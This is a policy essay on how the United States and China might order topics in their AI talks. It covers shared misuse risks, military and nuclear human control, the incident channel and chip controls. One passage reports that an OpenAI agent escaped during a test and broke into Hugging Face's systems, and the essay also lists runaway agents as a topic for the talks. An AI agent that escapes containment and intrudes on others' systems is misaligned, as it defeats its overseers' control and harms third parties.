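# Which topics the United States and China should take up first in AI talks

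## The talks so far and the question of order

The United States and China have held talks on artificial intelligence (AI), on and off, since 2024. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to make the talks regular and to open a channel through which each government can alert the other to a serious AI incident. They did not decide which subjects their officials should take up first, and governments and analysts disagree. Some would begin with the risk that terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen. Others would begin with military AI, exchanges between technical experts, or the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Still others doubt that talks can achieve much in any order.

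Sequencing means deciding which topics a negotiation takes up first, which later and which together. It matters for Washington and Beijing because they have little time and even less trust. Two friendly governments with time to spare could work on everything at once and come back to whatever failed. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026, they had about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI had to share that hour with many other topics. Trump brought up shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the trade balance and American farm exports. Xi raised Taiwan, drug trafficking, the return of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

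Because trust is low, the first topic can affect whether the talks continue. A small, useful result would help the officials who argued for talks at home to defend them, but a quarrel would weaken those officials, and there might be no second meeting. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, made this argument about farm trade, which he thought much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He told The Straits Times that the two sides may want "something relatively easy to start" and that an early result can also build trust. People who want the AI talks to open with an easy subject reason the same way. They are counting on spillover, in which agreement on one issue makes agreement on another more likely, but how often this happens is an open question. Settling the easy items early also leaves fewer of them for a package deal, in which the two sides settle several issues together and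 each gives way on what it values less.

### Shared risks and contested topics

A shared-risk topic is a danger that would harm both sides, whichever is ahead in AI. The standard example is a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen, since an epidemic would kill both Americans and Chinese. A contested topic is one where restraint or concessions by one side may benefit the other. American controls on chip exports are an example. Developers use advanced chips to train and run AI systems, so withholding chips from China slows Chinese developers and helps American ones stay ahead.

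People disagree about which topics are shared risks and which are contested. One example is human control, the principle that a person and not an AI system takes a given military decision. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the talks for the American side, insisted after Shenzhen that the principle had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was treating it as a shared risk. But in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described a Chinese military that wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. If Liao is right, human control is a contested topic, because keeping a person in every decision slows a military down, and the side that keeps the promise more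 faithfully may be at a disadvantage.

Cyberattacks are just as hard to place. In September Bessent suggested that the dialogue could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is non-state misuse, meaning harmful use of AI by criminals, terrorists or other private actors. In November he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Cyber misuse can therefore look like a risk both countries share or, when the attackers use Chinese models, like another reason for the United States to stay ahead of China.

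### The meetings, 2023 to 2026

- In November 2023 Xi and President Joe Biden, meeting in California, agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.
- In May 2024 officials met in Geneva for the only round of those talks under Biden.
- In November 2024 Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In May 2026 Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed in remarks that appear in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.
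- On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York ahead of Xi's visit, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).
- On 25 September 2026, the last day of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel.
- On 10 November 2026 Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
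- On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and where, by Bessent's account, both men agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

The talks in Geneva and New York were more than two years apart, and officials and reporters number the rounds differently. China's Ministry of Commerce described the September exchange as the first dialogue on AI held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Yeni Şafak, citing the US administration, reported that the first talks of the new dialogue would take place in November.

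### What the two governments agreed in September

The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on Friday 25 September. China announced the outcome the next day. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry presented AI as part of an eight-point consensus from a visit that also produced a $30 billion arrangement for reciprocal tariff cuts and a new trade council. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the AI points in a notice of a few lines, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

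The news articles *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) give the American wording. It appears below next to the Chinese wording.

| | White House, from Stan and Berkowitz | Chinese government, from Xinhua |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
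| Their purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| The next meeting | by November 2026 | in November |
| The channel | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two governments' accounts match almost line for line in substance, but they use different names for the technology. The Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry politely avoided adopting it. In a statement that Mint quotes, a spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". Two days later Guo was still calling the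 talks the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue. The name itself matters little, but the two governments differed in public about part of an agreement they had both announced.

They also differ, more seriously, about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. Guo called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for the whole world's use of AI, and repeated China's wish to give the United Nations the central role in governing the technology. So a modest technical subject, such as common methods for testing models, could attract Beijing as a step towards global rules and put off Washington for the same reason.

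The fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan noted, and Berkowitz added that nobody had made clear what kinds of notification each side would have to give the other. At the talks before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but the fact sheet does not adopt this fairly high threshold. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested triggers ranging from an AI agent breaking into a website to a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

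The agenda is just as loose, since "risks and benefits" could cover almost anything. Bessent has added details over time. In May he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. After the September summit he added AI agents that escape control as a topic. Mint's summary of his November speech listed four aims: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up the direct channel. Chip controls were not among them. These are one American official's remarks, and China has published no matching list.

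### Who runs the talks

Bessent and He Lifeng led the September exchange on AI as the heads of their countries' trade teams, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report by the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 on a commerce ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesperson said follow-up work would stay within the trade consultations. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, presented the New York meeting as groundwork for the summit.

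This arrangement affects which topics the talks can handle. A finance minister and a vice premier for the economy can agree that their governments will warn each other about incidents, and they can bring in specialists to compare ways of testing models. But they do not command armed forces or nuclear weapons, so a working agreement on military AI would need defence officials. Neither government has announced a role for them in the dialogue. The understanding about human control that Bessent described after Shenzhen came directly from the two presidents, and it's unclear who would turn it into a rule. VOA pointed out that no written statement from that meeting mentions it.

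Chip controls are an awkward topic for the talks. The US Commerce Department writes the rules, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies can rent. The American cabinet is divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring chip sales to China and Bessent taking a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the Chinese side, the ministry that speaks for the trade consultations also protests against the controls. On 1 December its spokesperson called the new rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two sides discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere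 of the AI talks. Because the trade teams are in charge of the AI talks, separate meetings may well involve the same people.

The set-up also exposes the AI talks to whatever happens in trade. Officials who negotiate over tariffs, soybeans and rare earths can easily offer a concession on AI in return for something else, or withhold one. This linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on progress on another, can happen without either side announcing it. For now, a trade truce that both countries have extended until 10 January 2027 holds the wider relationship together. If it lapses, the officials who run the AI dialogue would also have to rescue the truce.

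### Did the November round take place?

Only one report gives a precise date for the promised round. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November and that their teams were still working out the agenda and participants. According to a note in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), the next dialogue was due that month. By 2 December, no report had appeared that the meeting took place.

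The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no AI round took place, since officials can meet without announcing it. But the Chinese commerce ministry announced comparable meetings that month. On 19 November it disclosed that the Board of Trade, the new joint body for bilateral commerce, had met by video six days earlier. On 25 November it announced the first meeting, in Beijing, of the working group on agriculture, which belongs to the same set of trade bodies, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026). The ministry would probably also have announced an AI round led by the same trade teams. The Taiwanese report is also less credible because it describes the September commitment as a meeting within the fourth quarter, although both governments had named November.

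Washington might count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange it had promised. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and the American wording requires only an exchange by November. But the Chinese wording promised a "round" of talks, and part of an hour between two presidents would hardly qualify as one. A separate November meeting is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 large economies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The trade truce runs out less than four weeks later, so trade will probably take up much of their time, but there is some reason to spend the rest on AI. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead, but on 20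 November he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or give a date, as KJZZ reported. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. That plan could include AI.

The order of topics is still open, and people who follow the talks hold five main positions. Many would start with the risks both governments share, especially non-state misuse of AI for biological and cyber attacks, because neither government gains from the harm. Another group would start with military AI and nuclear weapons, where a mistake could do the most damage and where the presidents have already stated a principle. A third group would settle procedure before subject matter, starting with the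 incident channel and technical exchanges as confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. Advocates of linkage would include chip controls from the start because China has little reason to help with American worries while Washington restricts its access to computing power. Sceptics doubt that order matters much because September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that VOA reported on.

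## The case for starting with risks both governments share

Supporters of starting with shared risks argue that neither government can protect itself alone against an AI system that has escaped its developers' control or a terrorist with a pathogen, because companies in both countries build powerful models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, pointed out that people can misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If American models refused to help with a pathogen and an equally capable Chinese model agreed, a terrorist would use the Chinese one. The reverse is also true, so each government has reason to care about the other's safeguards.

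The two countries may also need each other's help after something goes wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao says an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it.

Supporters also expect that an agreement on shared risks, unlike an easing of chip controls, would take no advantage away from either side. If both governments promised to test new models for biological risk, their relative positions in AI would stay roughly the same. Since neither would lose anything by keeping the promise, both would have little reason to break it, and the agreement would require less trust and less checking than a limit on weapons.

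How much the two governments risk by discussing shared dangers depends on what their officials tell each other. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to unofficial expert talks (Track II dialogues), warns that discussions of AI risk can themselves spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would therefore have the two sides compare testing methods but withhold the prompts they use to get sensitive data out of a model and the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into one.

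Supporters are counting on an early result to protect the talks from opposition at home, and a shared risk is a suitable first topic for that. In May, Semafor found US senators divided over AI talks with China, though not along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, thought they would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. An agreement that handed over no technology would be easier to defend against Blumenthal's objection than one that eased chip controls.

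Finally, after a year of comparing tests for biological risk, the officials would know who on the other side can make decisions and whether the other government does what it says it will. They could then approach a harder subject with less suspicion, if spillover works as its supporters hope.

### A route to harder topics, or an end in itself

One argument for starting with shared risks is that progress on them could lead to agreement on contested topics. Another is that lowering the chance of catastrophe is worthwhile even if no further agreement follows, and someone can accept this argument without believing in any such spillover.

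Both versions of the case can support the same first topic, but they differ on what counts as failure. Suppose the two governments agree on tests for biological risk and keep the agreement, but make no progress on military AI or chips for ten years. That would disappoint anyone who wanted the tests to lead to progress on those other topics, but it would satisfy anyone who wanted the tests for their own sake, provided they made an attack less likely.

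The best opening topic can also depend on its purpose. A topic meant to prepare for talks on harder subjects should be easy and should bring together the people who will later handle those subjects, but it need not be very important. A topic chosen for its own sake has to reduce a serious danger.

Singer's proposal is an example of the stand-alone version. He wants a narrow conversation about extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. For example, the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. He rejects trading "chips for safety" and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. He hopes the two countries' work would become a foundation for safety measures elsewhere, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, but that is different from seeking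 a deal on chips or weapons.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat who is now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to arguing that talks on easier topics can lead to talks on harder ones. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel proposes starting with a working group on one or two of the most tractable subjects. The group would first exchange information, which requires little of either side, and then "ratchet up" into technical and political cooperation. Yet Kimmel would leave export controls in the economic talks, expects no treaty soon, and thinks the two sides will never agree on censorship. The proposal would therefore lead mainly to deeper cooperation on safety. Neither Singer nor Kimmel goes so far as to claim that work on pathogens will in time make chips or weapons negotiable.

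### The Tsinghua proposals

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published the article in September 2026, three weeks before the Washington summit. The article sorts the possible topics into three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of what researchers know about the risks of advanced AI.

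| Category of risk | What Xiao proposes | How Xiao rates the prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Measures to reduce cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure; a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities; joint work on watermarks, deepfakes and fraud | The clearest opportunity for early cooperation |
| Malfunction of advanced systems | Shared thinking on testing, incident reporting and responsible release; a technical working group that meets regularly | Room for convergence even during competition |
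| Systemic risks, meaning effects on society at large | Cooperation on protecting children, on jobs and on education | Perhaps the least politically sensitive |

Xiao puts misuse first, although systemic risks may be an easier place to start. A negotiator who wanted only a quick success could start with protecting children, which both governments already say they care about. Xiao mentions this as a way to show goodwill, but would still begin with criminals and terrorists. That choice fits the stand-alone version better, as does Xiao's modest aim for the dialogue, which is to manage shared risks and keep competition from turning into avoidable crises.

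The article names biological misuse, alongside cyber misuse, as a logical starting point. But the proposals under that heading concern cyberattacks, false content and fraud, and none deals specifically with pathogens. This may be partly due to the problem Singer described, since experts in biology have a strong common interest but also know a good deal that they should not tell each other. Officials who accept biological misuse as the standard example of a shared risk still have little to propose on it.

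Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and that experts are already discussing many of the technical questions. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Washington did the opposite in November with its new rules on remote access to chips. Under Xiao's condition, starting with shared risks would not avoid the contested topics, because the United States would have to hold back on chip controls, at least for a while, to give the talks on terrorism a fair start.

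Two other Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, reached a similar view in January 2024, before the Geneva round. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published an English translation of their article as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They saw more room for agreement on "non-traditional security", which covers threats such as terrorism and crime, than on defence. On defence, they thought the two countries might be more open about their positions and communicate to some extent about crises, but that the major AI powers would struggle to agree on arms control in the short term.

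Wang and Zhu cited as evidence an American declaration on military AI, which 46 countries had endorsed by November 2023. Its revised version had dropped a passage on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. They attributed the change to the sensitivity of nuclear forces, the wide spread of the technology and the difficulty of inspection.

Defence has since produced statements of principle at least as readily as counter-terrorism has, which complicates Wang and Zhu's view if such statements count as early results. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons before the end of 2024, and Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions more widely. Wang and Zhu were not entirely wrong, since neither understanding limits any weapon or provides for inspection.

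Their list of promising civilian topics also includes avoiding the "misuse of export control tools", alongside sharing experience of domestic regulation and fighting terrorism. Few officials in Washington would call export control misuse a shared risk. The two governments could therefore agree to start with non-traditional security and then find they had different topics in mind.

### Bessent's narrower aim

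Bessent is the American official closest to this position. In May he announced that the two countries would work on keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious weaknesses in software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

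Bessent's reasons differ from Xiao's. According to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026), he said that Washington could hold such talks "because we are in the lead" and doubted they would be happening if China were as far ahead. He also spoke of building American practices and values into the models and taking them to the world. On this reasoning, both countries face the danger, but the solution is American, and he would have less reason to talk if the US lead shrank.

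By September Bessent sounded less comfortable. He told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Eight days later, in a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, he offered to discuss "avoiding shared risks". In the New York talks that followed, the Americans kept chip controls out of their proposal for incident alerts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. So in practice he has separated the shared risks from at least one contested topic, much as Singer recommends. In his November speech, he said the need to "engage in new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advances.

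Bessent also said in his September statement that the talks should cover both closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Including open-weight models makes his aim harder to achieve, because once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can reliably keep them from a terrorist. The two governments would therefore have to discuss what developers may publish. Chinese companies could lose business under limits on publication, because they offer open-weight models that come close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. The premise that neither side loses an advantage by agreeing is therefore safer for an exchange of testing methods than for Bessent's aim. There is a larger dispute over how far biological and cyber misuse are shared risks at all.

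### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence of existing common ground. The researchers read 44 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in the original languages. They coded which of eight kinds of risk the documents raised and which methods of governance they favoured, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents from around the world. They then graded the overlap between the American and Chinese documents as strong, moderate or weak.

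Areas of strong or moderate overlap included concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. The documents from both countries also supported involving many kinds of stakeholders and using AI to improve safety. Overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to a model that helps a terrorist. Military use was not one of the eight risks, so the results do not show whether Washington and Beijing are closer on pathogens than on weapons.

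In the policymaker version of *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) say they left out topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. The absence of contested topics from their advice is therefore not evidence that such topics would fail.

Their recommendations do not put the topics in order either. They assign them to different groups of people, who could work at the same time:

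- The two governments would discuss national security matters, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to stop them spreading to non-state actors.
- Governments and companies would explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
- Industry groups would discuss content provenance, or how to show where a text or image came from.
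- Track II dialogues would take up newer ideas about safety and governance.

The topic that most supporters of this view would put first is one for the governments to discuss, even though the documents overlapped on it only moderately. The case for discussing it therefore has to rest more on how much harm the talks could prevent than on how similar the documents are.

Similar wording is a poor measure of willingness to agree. Most of the documents being compared concern what a government or company intends to do at home, and a country can want reliable AI without needing a foreign government's help to get it. The same words can also stand for different aims. Kimmel cites Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI, which could mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology against foreign threats. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves describe the search for common ground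 as only "one specific angle" from which to choose topics.

The two governments' documents have become more similar since then. Xiao points to an American executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, both from June 2026, and to Xi's speech the following month, which called for preventing "abuses and malicious use". Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks. The tests are better evidence of concern than a speech, because developing them took money and time.

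Kimmel tried to measure willingness more directly by surveying seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China and six people who worked in Track II talks on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on both the chance of progress between governments and the value in reducing serious risks. The topics with the highest combined ratings were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats that AI might enable, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

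This seems to support starting with shared risks, and Kimmel reads it that way, but the two groups differed over what was feasible. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic, while the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks. One was using new models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, which fits the shared-risk view well. The other was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The sample was very small, thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, and the officials included no serving Chinese negotiators. Still, those who had negotiated with China thought a nuclear topic more promising than biosecurity.

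## The case for starting with military AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is the worst harm the United States and China could do to each other, and only their governments and armed forces can start one. This is why some people would open the AI talks with military subjects. An AI system that mistakes an exercise for an attack, or pushes a commander to act before anyone has checked the facts, could turn a local clash into a war. The former American officials in Kimmel's survey were hopeful about talks on nuclear risk, which lends this view some support.

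If two presidents have only part of an hour for AI, they should arguably spend it on what only governments can settle, such as how the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, will use a weapon. Companies can compare ways of testing models, and scientists can meet in Track II dialogues, even when their governments are barely talking. This argument is weaker against starting with biological misuse than against starting with most other civilian topics, because some knowledge about pathogens is secret and governments would have to decide whether to share it.

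The two countries also have reason to discuss military AI soon, because the armed forces are adopting it now. On 30 September 2026, less than a week after the Washington summit, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other autonomous systems through the American armed forces, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon will test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, and it plans new career paths for their operators. The command will probably not exist until about a year after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), and an interim effort called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component, according to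 Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Once the services have budgets and careers that depend on autonomous weapons, limits on those weapons will probably meet more resistance in the Pentagon than they would today.

An AI error has already come close to causing an incident at sea. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly described it as carrying nuclear material. An officer took a second look and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The original report came from an American network, though CCTV has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses the American military.

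### Kissinger and Allison's proposal

In October 2023, Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, called for Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately around their meeting in California the following month. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, which gave the two countries a narrow window to set guidelines.

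Nuclear arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too fast to allow that much time. They wanted restraints in place before each country built AI into its security structure and machines began to set their own objectives. They wrote that some experts expected that to happen within five years, three of which have passed.

They proposed a modest agenda for the two presidents rather than a ban, because in their view no great power had ever given up a new technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Each president would describe how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks.

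Only part of this agenda is military. The question about companies is close to what Singer and Xiao want to discuss, and Kissinger and Allison also recalled that Washington and Moscow had talked about keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. So the essay supports involving the presidents early more strongly than it supports putting weapons ahead of pathogens.

In 2026, Atlantic Council analyst Kitsch Liao came closer to arguing that talks should start with military AI, although he did not rank it against other topics. He told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. Liao also said that people still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and he wants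 them to do that "homework" now. Developing these scenarios would suit a first round of military talks, because officers from both countries could work through imaginary crises without revealing how any real weapon works.

### Lima, November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI in general "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Both governments put the nuclear principle in writing.

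China published two accounts of the Lima meeting. The formal readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear principle but omits the sentence on military AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson's statement the next day, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. CCTV News repeated the two commitments together in October 2026, so Beijing does not seem to have dropped either.

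Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the choice of topic to reporters in Lima by saying that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control over nuclear weapons was a straightforward proposition to build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be able to agree on almost nothing in this area, though he did not think anyone was about to hand the launch decision to a machine. On this account, the Lima statement was valuable partly because it showed that the two countries could agree on something.

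Sullivan distinguished nuclear risk reduction from arms control. Arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He placed the Lima statement under risk reduction. A reporter reminded him that China had refused months earlier to sign a Seoul conference document that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not explain why China's position had changed.

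Little came of the agreement. Sullivan did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that Trump, who was to take office two months later, would carry it forward. There have been no reports since of American and Chinese defence officials meeting to turn the principle into rules. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement gave few details. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met as a group for the first time, and KJZZ reported that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

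### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Shenzhen understanding goes further than the one in Lima, if Bessent described it correctly. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported.

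The Chinese account is much vaguer. According to Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) relays the same line from Xinhua. Neither version mentions armed forces or weapons. Xi had already said at the White House in September that the development of AI should always be "under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). He was talking about AI in general.

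Trump did not clear this up when he spoke to NBC on 19 November. He said that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits, but when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he answered that they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026). VOA noted that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

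The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Bessent was at the table, so his account deserves some weight. Perhaps Xi agreed to everything Bessent described and Chinese officials left out the military part, as they had in their formal readout from Lima. Or perhaps Xi repeated his usual phrase and the Americans took it as agreement to something more specific. A Chinese spokesperson supplied the missing sentence within a day of Lima, but nothing similar happened after Shenzhen.

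### What a usable rule would need

"Human control" can describe quite different arrangements. A weapon may have to wait for a person to approve each attack, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". Or it may attack by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Bessent's word, "involved", could describe either arrangement, or even one in which a soldier switches the weapon on and leaves.

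Bessent's two versions of the understanding also give different answers in fairly ordinary cases:

| What happens | If a human must be involved in every military decision AI makes | If a human must be involved in launching a major operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An officer orders a raid by 300 drones, which then choose their own targets | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A warship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
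| A drone on patrol attacks a radar station without asking anyone | Forbidden | Allowed, unless a single strike counts as major |
| A commander takes ten seconds to approve a target list that software drew up | Allowed | Allowed |

The stricter version would outlaw automatic defences that navies have used for decades because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, while the looser version would permit almost everything that worries people about autonomous weapons. A usable rule has to fall between them, and negotiators would need to settle at least what counts as major, how much a single approval covers and what the approver must know.

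The size of an attack is a poor guide to whether it is major. One small drone that destroys a radar used to detect nuclear attack could look like the start of a nuclear war, while a raid by hundreds of drones on an empty airfield might not. The two governments could instead list the targets that only a human may decide to attack, such as nuclear forces, the systems that warn of nuclear attack, and ships with crews aboard. A list would be easier to apply than the word "major", but each side would have to tell the other which of its systems it most fears losing.

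The officer in the first row of the table approved the raid without knowing what the drones would find. If approval covers a whole operation, one order can authorise attacks on targets that nobody has seen. But requiring approval for every strike would defeat much of the purpose of large groups of drones, since no staff could keep up with them. A compromise would limit each approval by time, area and type of target, so that an officer might authorise attacks on warships in a certain stretch of sea for two hours.

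Human control means little unless the person deciding knows which information came from an AI system and has time to question it. In the merchant ship incident, people were in charge throughout, but they still nearly boarded the ship because they did not know at first that a chatbot had helped to write the report.

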